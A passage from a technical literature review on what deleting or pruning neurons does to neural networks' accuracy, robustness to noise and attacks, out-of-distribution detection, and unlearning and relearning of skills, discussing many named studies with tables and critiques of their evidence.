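The search alone is weak evidence that pruning helps, because ten questions are too few to tell 256 candidates apart. In one SST-2 example, the intact model got two of the ten wrong and the chosen pruned model got all ten right, but a model with 80% accuracy would get all ten right 11% of the time by chance. The separate test set provides stronger evidence, since the error rate there fell from about 11% to 6.5%. The method also gave similar results with different questions. Over five random draws of ten BoolQ questions,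 the pruned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 75.2% for the intact model.

However, the ten questions came from the target task, so the experiment shows only that someone with ten labelled examples of a new task can find influential neurons worth removing. This does not mean that a model's most influential neurons usually harm generalisation, because the search discards every layer in which removing them lowers accuracy. Ali and colleagues take the top neurons in those layers to be essential.

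The scale of the removal also helps explain why this result differs from the collapse that Siam and colleagues saw when they pruned the top-ranked neurons in every layer. Removing 35% of the neurons in one of the 32 layers takes out only about 1% of the model's feed-forward neurons.

The shortcut explanation is plausible but unproven. *NeuronTune* (2025) shows, in a simple linear model, that silencing a neuron helps if the neuron still relies on the shortcut after the shortcut has stopped predicting the class. Ali and colleagues did not check whether their neurons behave this way. A neuron that favoured "yes" whatever the question would also raise the model's confidence, and removing it could improve accuracy on yes/no questions without improving the model's reasoning. Testing the pruned models both on data where the supposed shortcut works and on data where it fails would help to decide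 between these explanations.

### Keeping the middle to detect unfamiliar images

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed neurons from both ends of a ranking and kept the middle. They aimed to detect images that belong to none of the training classes, rather than to classify images under difficult conditions. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign one of its classes to a photograph of a fabric texture, often with high confidence. A detector is meant to flag the photograph instead.

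The detector computes one number from the class scores f₁, f₂ and so on, called the energy:

E = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

Large class scores make the energy strongly negative, which the detector treats as a sign that the image is familiar. Chen and colleagues measured how sensitive the energy is to each weight in the final layer by averaging the absolute gradient over the training images. A neuron's sensitivity is the average sensitivity of its outgoing weights.

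In the final layer, the gradient for the weight from a neuron to class j has size pⱼ × |h|, where h is the neuron's activity and pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average over K classes is |h|/K. Ranking final-layer neurons by this sensitivity is therefore the same as ranking them by mean absolute activity. The method removes the neurons that are most and least active on the training data and keeps those in between.

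This pruning improved detection in ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier with 2,048 neurons before its final layer. Chen and colleagues set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted. Pruning reduced that share from 58.4% to 29.1%, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images. In a vision transformer with 768 neurons before its final layer, the share fell from 32.1% to 26.2%. Almost all the benefit in ResNet50 came from removing the most active neurons, and removing the least active ones as well added little. Pruning neurons at random did worse.

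Pruning can help a network detect unfamiliar images even if it makes the network a worse classifier, as long as it lowers confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Chen and colleagues avoided making classification worse by using the original final layer for classification and the pruned one only for detection. When they classified with pruned weights, removing the most sensitive 1% lowered accuracy on familiar images from 76.1% to 71.6%, and removing the most sensitive 5% lowered it to 56.4%. Removing the least sensitive 40% lowered it only to 75.1%. The most sensitive weights were thus the most useful for classification and also a source of misplaced confidence.

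The team chose how much to prune by searching for the percentages that worked best on 50,000 familiar images and 50,000 unfamiliar ones from another collection. The results show that middle-ranked neurons can be enough to detect unfamiliar images, but not that these neurons alone could classify noisy or shifted pictures of familiar classes.

### Neurons that stay in the ranking

A neuron that ranks high on one sample of data may not on another. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by testing for this instability. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they took 50 images and ranked the 3,840 feature maps at four points in ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet50. They repeated the ranking 1,000 times, giving each image a 60% chance of being left out each time. They kept a feature map in the class's "circuit" only if they could be statistically confident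 that it would rank high enough to be selected in more than 95% of such samples.

The threshold guarantees that the selected feature maps remain selected after up to r changes to the set of images, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log(p) rounded down. Here, p is the probability of dropping an image and τ is the required share of samples. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the ratio is 1.17, so r = 1, and adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change the decision. The guarantee covers which feature maps are in the circuit, not accuracy on new images.

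Anani and colleagues tested each circuit by setting all other feature maps at those four points to zero and measuring accuracy on images of the circuit's class. The table gives the percentage correct at each method's best circuit size, using a gradient-based ranking. The last column shows the share of feature maps in the stable circuits.

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary top-ranked circuit | Stable circuit | Share kept |
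|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7 | 60 | 94 | 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, weather and settings) | 20 | 73 | 93 | 27% |
| ImageNet with defocus blur | 57 | 72 | 92 | 42% |

In this table, accuracy on difficult photographs rises from 7% to 94% when two thirds of the network is removed, but this doesn't show that the removal improves recognition. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, while the whole network has to choose among 1,000 classes. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the feature maps that support rival classes could push the output towards the right class without improving recognition. The circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, a collection of objects from outside the 1,000 classes, where a high score can hardly mean that a circuit recognises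 its class. Running each circuit on images of other classes would show how often it wrongly assigns them to its own.

Comparing stable circuits with ordinary ones is more informative, because both have this advantage. Feature maps that ranked at the top on only some samples tended to do harm when kept. In the circuit for digital watches, these unstable maps mostly responded to hands and wrists, while the stable ones responded to watch faces. This fits the idea that the unstable maps respond to a shortcut. Stable circuits also overlapped more than ordinary ones when the team repeated the selection on shifted images.

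The benefit varies greatly with the method and the network. With feature maps ranked by activity, stability raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 20% to 36%, far less than with the gradient-based ranking. In a vision transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed in best accuracy by about two points at most. The corruption test used only mild defocus blur, which smooths an image instead of adding random noise, so these results can't show which neurons protect a network from noisy pixels.

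### The same neurons scored for accuracy and for attack

The experiments above rank neurons once and then test the damaged network. Another approach scores every neuron twice, once for its contribution to clean accuracy and once for its contribution to some failure, and compares the scores. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) did this for adversarial attacks.

Their score comes from the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. Start with every neuron silenced and switch them on one by one in a random order. A neuron's contribution in that order is the change in performance when it comes on, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all orders:

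φᵢ = average over orders of [V(earlier neurons and i) − V(earlier neurons)]

V is any measure of the network's performance when only the listed neurons are active. Shapley values can detect redundancy that ablating one neuron at a time misses. Suppose accuracy is 90% with either or both of two neurons and 10% with neither. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change accuracy, so single ablation would give both an importance of zero. When the neurons are switched on in sequence, the first of the two adds 80 points and the second adds none. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 40 points.

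Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They silenced each filter by fixing its output at its mean. There are too many removal orders to test them all, so they sampled orders at random and spent most of the computation on filters near the cut-off for the top 100. Removing the 10 filters ranked most important for accuracy on clean images lowered that accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

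They then scored the same filters for their contribution to an attack that alters each image so that the network assigns it to a randomly chosen wrong class. The performance measure was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images, so filters scored highly if they helped the attack and contributed little to ordinary classification. Zeroing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 74% to 67%, so the filters most important to the attack were generally not those most important to clean accuracy. The damaged network also classified many of the attacked images correctly.

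The filters that matter for the attack and those that matter for clean accuracy overlap more than their scores suggest. Ghorbani and Zou describe the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, 0.3, as low, but the attack score already subtracts clean accuracy. Shapley values add up across performance measures, so if a filter contributes s to the attack's success and c to clean accuracy, its attack score is s − c. The covariance of s − c with c equals the covariance of s and c minus the variance of c, so it can be positive only if s and c tend to rise together. This argument holds exactly for ordinary correlations and only roughly for rank correlations, but the result makes sense, since an attacker can't steer a network towards a chosen class if the network can no longer recognise anything. Reporting s and c separately would show how closely they are related.

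The defence also fails when the attacker designs new images for the damaged network instead of reusing those designed for the intact one. Attacks designed for other networks became less successful, by 37% on average, so outdated attack images don't fully explain the repair. Removing 16 random filters would be a useful comparison, because an attack fitted closely to one network may weaken after any change to it.

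The same method gave a clearer result for a shift in the data. Ghorbani and Zou took a small network trained to identify gender from photographs of celebrities and scored its filters by their effect on accuracy on a second set of faces, balanced by gender and race. Zeroing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on the second set from 84.9% to 91.7%, and on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the original photographs fell only slightly, so some filters that did little for those photographs were harmful on the second set. Finding these filters required examples of the new data, as it did for Ali and colleagues.

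Later work uses Shapley values to look for neurons behind other failures. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) ranks neurons by their responsibility for changes in the loss, to test networks for mistakes. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) deals with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an answer the attacker chose. Defenders often prune the most active neurons, but this can also remove normal neurons that are very active, especially when few samples are available. The paper's method instead prunes by Shapley value, estimated from 40 rounds of sampling.

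Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, ran the test closest to the worked example at the start of this section, although they removed individual weights instead of neurons and used attacks instead of random noise. They removed weights from the lowest value upwards, from the highest downwards, and in a narrow band that moved through the whole range. After each removal, they measured accuracy on clean and attacked images and divided it by the intact network's accuracy on the same kind of image. By this measure, removing set B in the worked example would leave 0.99 of the original accuracy on clean images and 0.71 on noisy ones, a difference of 0.28. For set A, the difference would be only 0.03.

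Pravin and colleagues assume as a baseline that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of weights removed, and they call weights "antifragile" if the network does better than that. If a network kept 80% of its accuracy after losing half its weights, those weights would count as antifragile, even though removing them made the network less accurate. The label therefore often means that the weights are redundant, not that removing them improves the network.

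### Random noise in the input

Robustness to attacks is a poor guide to robustness to random noise, since a change that improves one can reduce the other, as Leavitt and Morcos found when they penalised selectivity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, tested the same damaged networks against both. They scored each feature map by how much its activity changed, on average, between a clean image and an attacked copy. In a VGG-16 classifier for CIFAR-10, they multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% by a factor β below 1. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of feature maps drawn at random from the rest, and averaged the results over three draws.

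Damping the sensitive feature maps, those that an attack disturbed most, made clean accuracy collapse when β fell to about 0.7, while damping randomly chosen maps hardly changed it. The sensitive maps were therefore also essential for classifying clean images. At β = 0.95, both kinds of damped network had similar clean accuracy, and the one with damped sensitive maps withstood attacks better, but it did worse with stronger damping.

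The result at β = 0.95 is the most useful because the two networks are equally accurate on clean images. It suggests that the sensitive feature maps account for some of the network's vulnerability to attack as well as much of its accuracy. The reversal under stronger damping is mostly a floor effect, since a network that can't classify clean images can't classify attacked ones either. Once accuracy has collapsed on all images, low accuracy on attacked ones is poor evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that sensitive neurons are responsible for robustness as well as accuracy.

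They ran the same comparison on images with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel, and reached the same overall conclusion. This is the nearest published test to removing neurons by rank and measuring accuracy on noisy inputs, but it damps neurons instead of removing them. Damping preserves the information in a neuron's output, so the network loses less than it would from an ablation. The ranking also comes from attacks, and random noise may disturb different neurons.

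Other measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that it does. Under attack, the relative change in activity grew from layer to layer. Under Gaussian noise, it peaked in the third layer, dropped suddenly and then grew again. Early layers detect edges and textures, which pixel noise disrupts directly. If the neurons that protect a network from noise are mostly in those layers, a ranking based on attacks or on the last hidden layer could easily miss them.

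How a network was trained can matter more than which neurons an experimenter damps. In one case, training a VGG-16 on attacked images as well as clean ones also protected it from random noise. The ordinary VGG-16 scored 91.1% on clean images and 39.9% under the strongest Gaussian noise, while the copy trained on attacked images scored 85.1% and 79.5%. This training reduced the gap from 51.2 points to 5.6 and made the feature maps less sensitive throughout the network.

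Neuron sensitivity can also mean how strongly the output reacts to a neuron, rather than how strongly the neuron reacts to the input. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) measures the output's sensitivity to neurons in a related network, VGG-19, and finds similar distributions after ordinary and adversarial training. Most neurons in both networks were sensitive enough for an attacker to exploit. The two findings are compatible, because adversarial training could make neurons harder to disturb without reducing how much a disturbed neuron affects the output. Noise does the most damage through neurons that score high on both kinds of sensitivity, so ranking neurons by only one kind is incomplete.

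Some noise experiments add the noise to neurons inside the network rather than to the input data. *NeuCEPT* (2022) tests a ranking of neurons by protecting the top ones from added noise and checking whether the network stays accurate. *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (2024) compares adding noise to the highest-ranked (essential) and lowest-ranked (non-essential) neurons. Accuracy on clean images held up until about 90% of neurons received noise when the non-essential ones came first, but it fell with only 20% when the noise went into essential neurons. Accuracy under attack rose in both cases. Random activity makes it harder for an attacker to calculate a harmful change to the image, so the rise does not show that either group of neurons is responsible for robustness.

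None of these experiments ranks neurons by their importance on clean data, deletes the top, middle or bottom of the ranking without retraining, and measures accuracy on inputs with random noise. Such a test appears to be missing from the literature. The gap is widest for middle-ranked neurons, which Chen and colleagues kept for detection but did not test on classifying noisy images. An equivalent test for language models would delete neurons by rank and use text with random typing errors or missing words, whereas Ali and colleagues changed the task and left the quality of the text the same.

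Existing methods would be enough for such a test. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted images include several kinds of random noise, and researchers could score one set of ablated networks on all of them. The test needs several kinds because, as in the two-neuron example, the same neuron can cancel noise that also reaches its neighbours but add to noise that does not. Comparing these results with those from removing random sets of neurons, equal in size and from the same layers, would show directly whether real networks contain neurons like set B.

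## Pruned and retrained networks on unfamiliar data

Researchers have tested pruned networks on noisy and shifted data far more often than ablated networks, but they usually train the pruned networks further before testing them. The remaining neurons adapt during this training, so even if a pruned network performs well on noisy data, researchers learn little about how the removed neurons affected robustness. The extra training may also have improved robustness by itself.

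Many of these studies also remove individual weights instead of whole neurons (filters, in a convolutional network). Removing even 90% of the weights can leave every neuron in place with fewer inputs, so these studies are weak evidence about the role of particular neurons.

### What fine-tuning hides

In *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025), researchers removed whole neurons and measured accuracy before and after fine-tuning. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs, some of which they had corrupted with noise. An automatic method sorted the training images into a probably clean group and a probably noisy one. To find neurons sensitive to the noise, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted an image's group from the activity of one layer's neurons. They removed the 15% of that layer's neurons with the largest coefficients, then fine-tuned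 the network on the images judged clean.

For comparison, the researchers also ranked neurons by four simpler measures of how differently each one behaved on the two groups. The intact network was 69.4% accurate.

| Measure used to choose neurons | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 24.2% | 80.2% |
| Standard deviation of activity | 41.4% | 79.9% |
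| Mean absolute activity | 47.1% | 79.7% |
| Root-mean-square activity | 50.7% | 78.9% |
| Share of images on which the neuron is active | 54.8% | 78.5% |

Which neurons were removed made a difference of 30.6 points before fine-tuning, but only 1.7 points afterwards. The intact network depended on some neurons far more than on others, which is not apparent from the last column alone.

The data only partly separate the effect of pruning from that of fine-tuning. A new network trained from scratch on the images judged clean reached 73.0%, so selecting better data accounts for perhaps 3.6 of the 10.8 points gained. The other 7.2 could come from pruning, or from giving an already trained network 30 more passes through clean data. Fine-tuning the intact network on the same images would distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include this control.

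The fine-tuned network also did a little better on noisy images. With noise in 80% of the test images, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 35.7%, while on a clean test set it rose from 74.0% to 82.9%. If the noisy images were a random four fifths of the test set, accuracy on those images alone rose from about 17% to 24%. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy therefore grew slightly, from about 57 points to 59, so the network became more accurate overall but no less sensitive to noise.

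### The conflict over corrupted images

Between 2019 and 2021, three groups reached different conclusions about what pruning does to robustness. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, removed single weights, smallest first, at intervals during training. They trained 30 copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet at each level of pruning and tested some of the networks on corrupted images:

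| Test images | Intact | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed | Relative loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 5% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 8% |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 28% |
| Impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 40% |

Random noise did by far the most damage. The ratio of accuracy under Gaussian noise to clean accuracy fell only from 0.59 to 0.56 at 70% pruning, but it dropped to 0.45 at 90%, so the networks lost robustness as well as general accuracy.

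Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images that pruning affected. They flagged an image if the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the intact networks. At 90% pruning, they flagged 5,136 of the 50,000 test images. Pruning did not cause all of these changes. Rounding the weights to 16 bits instead of pruning left accuracy almost unchanged, yet they still flagged 2,019 images. Around 2,000 images are therefore probably borderline cases on which any two groups of separately trained networks would disagree.

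The same caution applies to the results for whole classes, where the evidence for selective forgetting is strong for heavy pruning but weak for light pruning. At 90% pruning, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than average. At 30% pruning, the figure was 68, but a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pick out about 50 classes by chance.

The flagged images were often difficult. The intact network classified only 40% of them correctly. Volunteers judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required telling very similar classes apart, compared with 9% of other images in each case. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms performance on rare examples, but these results are at least as consistent with harm to performance on ambiguous examples.

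In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) compared removing single weights with removing whole filters. They pruned in rounds and repeated the full training after each round. They measured the largest share of the network they could remove while keeping its error no more than half a percentage point above the intact network's. The table gives this share for networks whose smallest weights or filters were removed first. The figures for corrupted images are averages over many kinds of corruption.

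| Network and training data | Weights, clean images | Weights, corrupted images | Filters, clean images | Filters, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

For ResNet20 under several kinds of random noise, the share that could be pruned without losing more than half a point of accuracy was close to zero. Because that limit is strict, a share near zero does not necessarily mean a large drop in accuracy. On average across corruptions, pruning reduced this network's accuracy by 2 to 3 points more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

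After retraining, a pruned network still agreed with the original network's predictions on noisy images more often than a separately trained network did. This agreement decreased as more weights were pruned.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, found that pruning can also improve robustness. They applied six methods of weight pruning to five CIFAR-10 networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the results on 15 kinds of corruption. The methods fall into three pairs:

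- **Traditional pruning** removes weights once after training and then fine-tunes, or removes them gradually during training. Both versions made networks less robust, especially at high levels of pruning.
- **Rewinding** trains the network fully, removes some weights and trains it fully again, in repeated rounds. One version resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and the other resets only the learning rate. Both gave moderate gains in accuracy and robustness.
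- **Pruning at initialisation** never trains the weights at all. It starts with random weights and searches for a subset that already classifies well. These networks gained the most robustness, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less when we compare results for the same pruning method. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning gradually during training reduces robustness, and Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same.

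The results of Liebenwein and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because their retraining closely resembles the version of rewinding that resets only the learning rate. So the retraining schedule can't be the whole explanation. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that a network needs enough spare capacity to benefit from pruning. This fits the results for WRN16-8, a wide network, since corrupting the images barely reduced the share of its weights that could be removed. It doesn't explain why VGG-16, which could also lose 98% of its weights on clean images, could lose only 81% on corrupted ones.

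The two groups also measured different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the corruptions, so large gains on some could outweigh losses on others. Liebenwein and colleagues calculated the share of weights they could prune for each corruption and then averaged those shares, so improvements in accuracy didn't count. If they could remove 98% of weights for 12 kinds of corruption but none for three kinds of noise, the average would be 78%, even if accuracy on the 12 had risen. Pruning could therefore increase a network's robustness by one measure and reduce it by the other.

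The type of image may matter too. Diffenderfer and colleagues found gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs, while the other two groups found losses on ImageNet.

Training on altered images can restore some of the robustness that pruning removes. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine kinds of corruption in training and retraining, they could prune much more without losing accuracy on corrupted images, though results still varied for corruptions left out of training. The left-out corruptions came from the same broad families as those used in training (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), so the benefit may not extend to unfamiliar kinds. Diffenderfer and colleagues also got their best results with altered training images. One wide network trained this way scored 91.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with 96% of its weights removed.

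The networks pruned at initialisation are the least informative about the effects of removing individual neurons. They were pruned before any training, so their robustness can't show what would happen if a trained network lost its most or least important neurons.

### Pruning as noise and as extra training

Rewinding gives a pruned network several times as much training as the intact network it is compared with. The gains could therefore come from removing weights, from the disturbance that removal causes during training, or from the additional training.

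Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, argue for the disturbance. They removed whole filters from CIFAR-10 networks at intervals during training and measured how much each removal hurt:

instability = (accuracy before pruning − accuracy just after) / accuracy before pruning

Instability is the fraction of accuracy lost immediately after pruning, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives an instability of 0.25. Pruning methods that caused larger immediate falls tended to produce more accurate networks by the end of training. The correlation between stability (1 minus instability) and final accuracy was −0.73 in VGG11 and −0.43 in ResNet18. Removing the filters with the largest weights caused a larger immediate fall than removing those with the smallest, but often gave better final accuracy.

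Removing large filters sharply reduced accuracy, so they are not necessarily useless or harmful. Accuracy recovered only because the other filters learned to work without them, which Bartoldson and colleagues compare to dropout.

If disturbance is what helps, removing the filters temporarily should be enough. To test this, the researchers set the largest filters to zero for 50 training batches and then let them resume learning. Final accuracy was about the same as with permanent removal. Adding random noise to the weights also improved accuracy, provided it lasted long enough. However, when the researchers removed 59% of ResNet18's parameters instead of 46%, removing the largest filters no longer beat removing the smallest.

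The table of five neuron rankings above shows the same pattern, with the rankings that did more damage before fine-tuning giving higher accuracy afterwards. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a quarter of the training data, and when they fine-tuned only the pruned layer, so the table is weak evidence for it.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) tested the role of extra training directly in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They pruned individual weights from VGG-16 in rounds, resetting the learning rate each time, and gave a second network the same training without pruning it. The two networks were equally accurate on new CIFAR-10 images as long as the pruned one kept more than 1% of its weights.

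Both studies suggest that a network can generalise better without becoming smaller, but they disagree about whether this requires removing parts of it temporarily. Extra training is unlikely to explain the differences that Bartoldson and colleagues found between filters, because they compared ways of pruning within training runs of similar length. But each return to a high learning rate in Jin and colleagues' experiment may also disturb the network, so a broader version of the disturbance account could explain both results.

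Removing weights did help when some training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 15%, 30% or 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Pruning VGG-16 by the best amount improved accuracy on new images by 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6% respectively. The intact network fitted wrongly labelled images almost as well as correctly labelled ones, with losses differing by only 0.03 to 0.13. In the pruned networks, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97, so they had largely failed to memorise the wrong labels. Making the network narrower had a similar effect, which suggests that the benefit comes from having fewer weights.

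Hooker and colleagues may have observed the same process. A heavily pruned network has less capacity to fit examples that don't follow the general pattern. Failing to fit them improves generalisation if their labels are wrong, but harms it if they are unusual and correctly labelled.

The main experiments by Bartoldson et al. and Jin et al. measured accuracy on clean images, so they don't establish why rewinding improved robustness to corruption. Testing their controls on noisy images would help explain it. If an intact network with the same extra training became as robust as the pruned one, removal would not be the cause. Comparing networks that had lost large, small or randomly chosen filters would then show whether the choice of neurons still matters after retraining.

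### Pruning and adversarial attacks

Research on attacks has focused on preserving a network's existing robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for doing this and retested those with usable code under a single, stronger set of attacks. Earlier papers had often used weaker attacks and overstated robustness by up to 6.4 points. This error is larger than many of the differences between methods, so the older rankings are unreliable.

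Two of the methods, HARP and PwoA, make an instructive pair because Piras and colleagues started both from the same intact ResNet18, which had trained on attacked images. These are the results on CIFAR-10 after each method removed filters at the 90% level and trained the network further:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 81.3% | 49.5% |
| Pruned with HARP | 77.9% | 41.6% |
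| Pruned with PwoA | 76.4% | 28.6% |

The pruned networks differ by only 1.5 points on clean images but by 13 points under attack. One likely reason is that HARP continues to train on attacked images, while PwoA trains the pruned network to copy the intact network's outputs. The methods also choose filters differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining.

Removing individual weights did less damage. With 90% of weights removed, HARP's clean accuracy was 83.4%, two points above the intact network's, but its accuracy under attack was 45.4%, four points below the intact network's. Measuring only clean accuracy would have missed this drop.

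How much was pruned from each layer also mattered considerably. Piras and colleagues tested the simplest method, removing the smallest weights, with and without a rule that takes little compute and divides the cuts between layers. At 99% pruning, the rule raised ResNet18's accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 37.0%, better than several far more elaborate methods. A poor result from pruning may therefore come from cutting too much from one layer rather than from losing especially important neurons.

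This evidence comes almost entirely from convolutional image classifiers. Piras and colleagues say that pruning for robustness to attack is unexplored in vision transformers and largely unexplored in work on language. Siam and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can restore much of a pruned language model's accuracy on its speciality, but they did not test whether the fine-tuned models could handle misspelt, reworded or deliberately misleading questions.

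## Experiments on forgetting and relearning

A network can forget a skill when neurons are deleted or when it is trained further. Developers may also want to make a network forget something, such as a copyrighted photograph that an image generator reproduces. Researchers call all three results forgetting, but they test them differently. Deleting neurons does not change the surviving weights, while further training keeps every neuron in place. Deliberate removal succeeds only if the network retains everything else it has learned.

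### Deleting one skill

*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) prunes the neurons that matter more to one capability than to the model's overall performance. A neuron that is important to everything the model does ranks low for pruning, even if the unwanted capability also depends on it. The study found that different tasks rely on different neurons, which makes selective deletion possible. However, *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) still described the effect of such pruning on overall capabilities as unknown.

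Removing neurons to erase one concept can damage related concepts just as much. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, then zeroed the top half. The F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right, fell by 94.9% for place names and by 96% for names of all kinds.

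Part of the problem is that skills share neurons. *Forget-It-All* (2026) removes several concepts at once from an image generator and separates neurons tied to those concepts from "concept-agnostic" ones. Removing both groups erased the concepts but produced poor images. Keeping a small share of the concept-agnostic neurons markedly improved the images while the concepts stayed forgotten, but keeping too many weakened the forgetting.

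Targeting fewer neurons doesn't necessarily limit the damage. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) selects neurons in a language model and trains a component called a router to turn them down. At the best setting, the model scored 0.055 for material it should have forgotten (lower is better) and 0.418 for retained ability. Selecting a fifth as many neurons worsened the scores to 0.101 and 0.354, because the router compensated by turning the selected neurons down harder.

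Deleting single connections may be more precise than deleting whole neurons, since a neuron that serves two skills may have some connections that matter to only one of them. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that ablating individual weights removed an unwanted skill much better than ablating the neurons that were most active on that skill and least active on others. The weights were ranked by multiplying the activations at the two ends of each connection.

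Training can also concentrate many skills in a few neurons. In *Learning by Active Forgetting for Neural Networks* (2021), Peng, Sun and colleagues added layers that learn to suppress unimportant neurons. In a clothing classifier, deleting almost 80% of the neurons, starting with the least important, lowered accuracy by less than 10%, but deleting fewer than 5%, starting with the most important, made the network collapse. A photograph classifier with the same kind of layer failed on almost every class after losing its most important neurons.

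### Relearning a deleted skill

Lo and colleagues retrained their damaged models on the original task and measured the F1 score for names of all kinds:

| Model and neurons removed | Intact | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
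| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT regained nearly all its performance within two epochs of retraining. The neurons that responded most strongly to place names were most common in its last layer before pruning, but two layers earlier after retraining. The neurons that took over this role had often already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

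This recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the models may have learned the task again. The original fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, and the retraining used the same task. Training an equally damaged model that had never learned the task would show whether the earlier training helped.

The ranking is also questionable, because removing a random half of the neurons in DistilGPT2 did far more damage than removing the top half. The neurons that responded most selectively to place names were therefore not the most important ones. Still, the experiment shows that pruning a skill doesn't stop a model from learning it again. If a developer publishes a pruned model, anyone with suitable training data may be able to restore the skill.

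Chen and colleagues come closest to comparing recovery at the top, middle and bottom of a ranking, although they removed individual weights rather than neurons and tested only one task at a time. They divided the weights of image classifiers into tenths by size, then held one tenth at zero while retraining the rest for 20 epochs. When they removed the largest tenth from ResNet18 or ResNet50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing. Accuracy recovered after they removed any other tenth, and sometimes exceeded its original level. However, the paper's abstract reports a lasting loss of only 10 to 20% for the largest tenth, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

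Every tenth contains the same number of weights, so the number removed can't explain the difference. The difference may come from where the weights are, because they are ranked across the whole network and the largest may be concentrated in a few layers. When Chen and colleagues divided the top tenth more finely, the ResNets recovered from every removal except that of a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

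They also added the same small amount to every weight in each tenth, one tenth at a time, without retraining. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 45.2 points for the largest tenth, 5.0 and 3.5 points for the two middle tenths, and 1.3 points for the smallest. Doing the same to a random tenth lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. The order was less regular on a second set of photographs, where one operation did more damage in some of the lower tenths than in the top one.

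### Training that overwrites an old task

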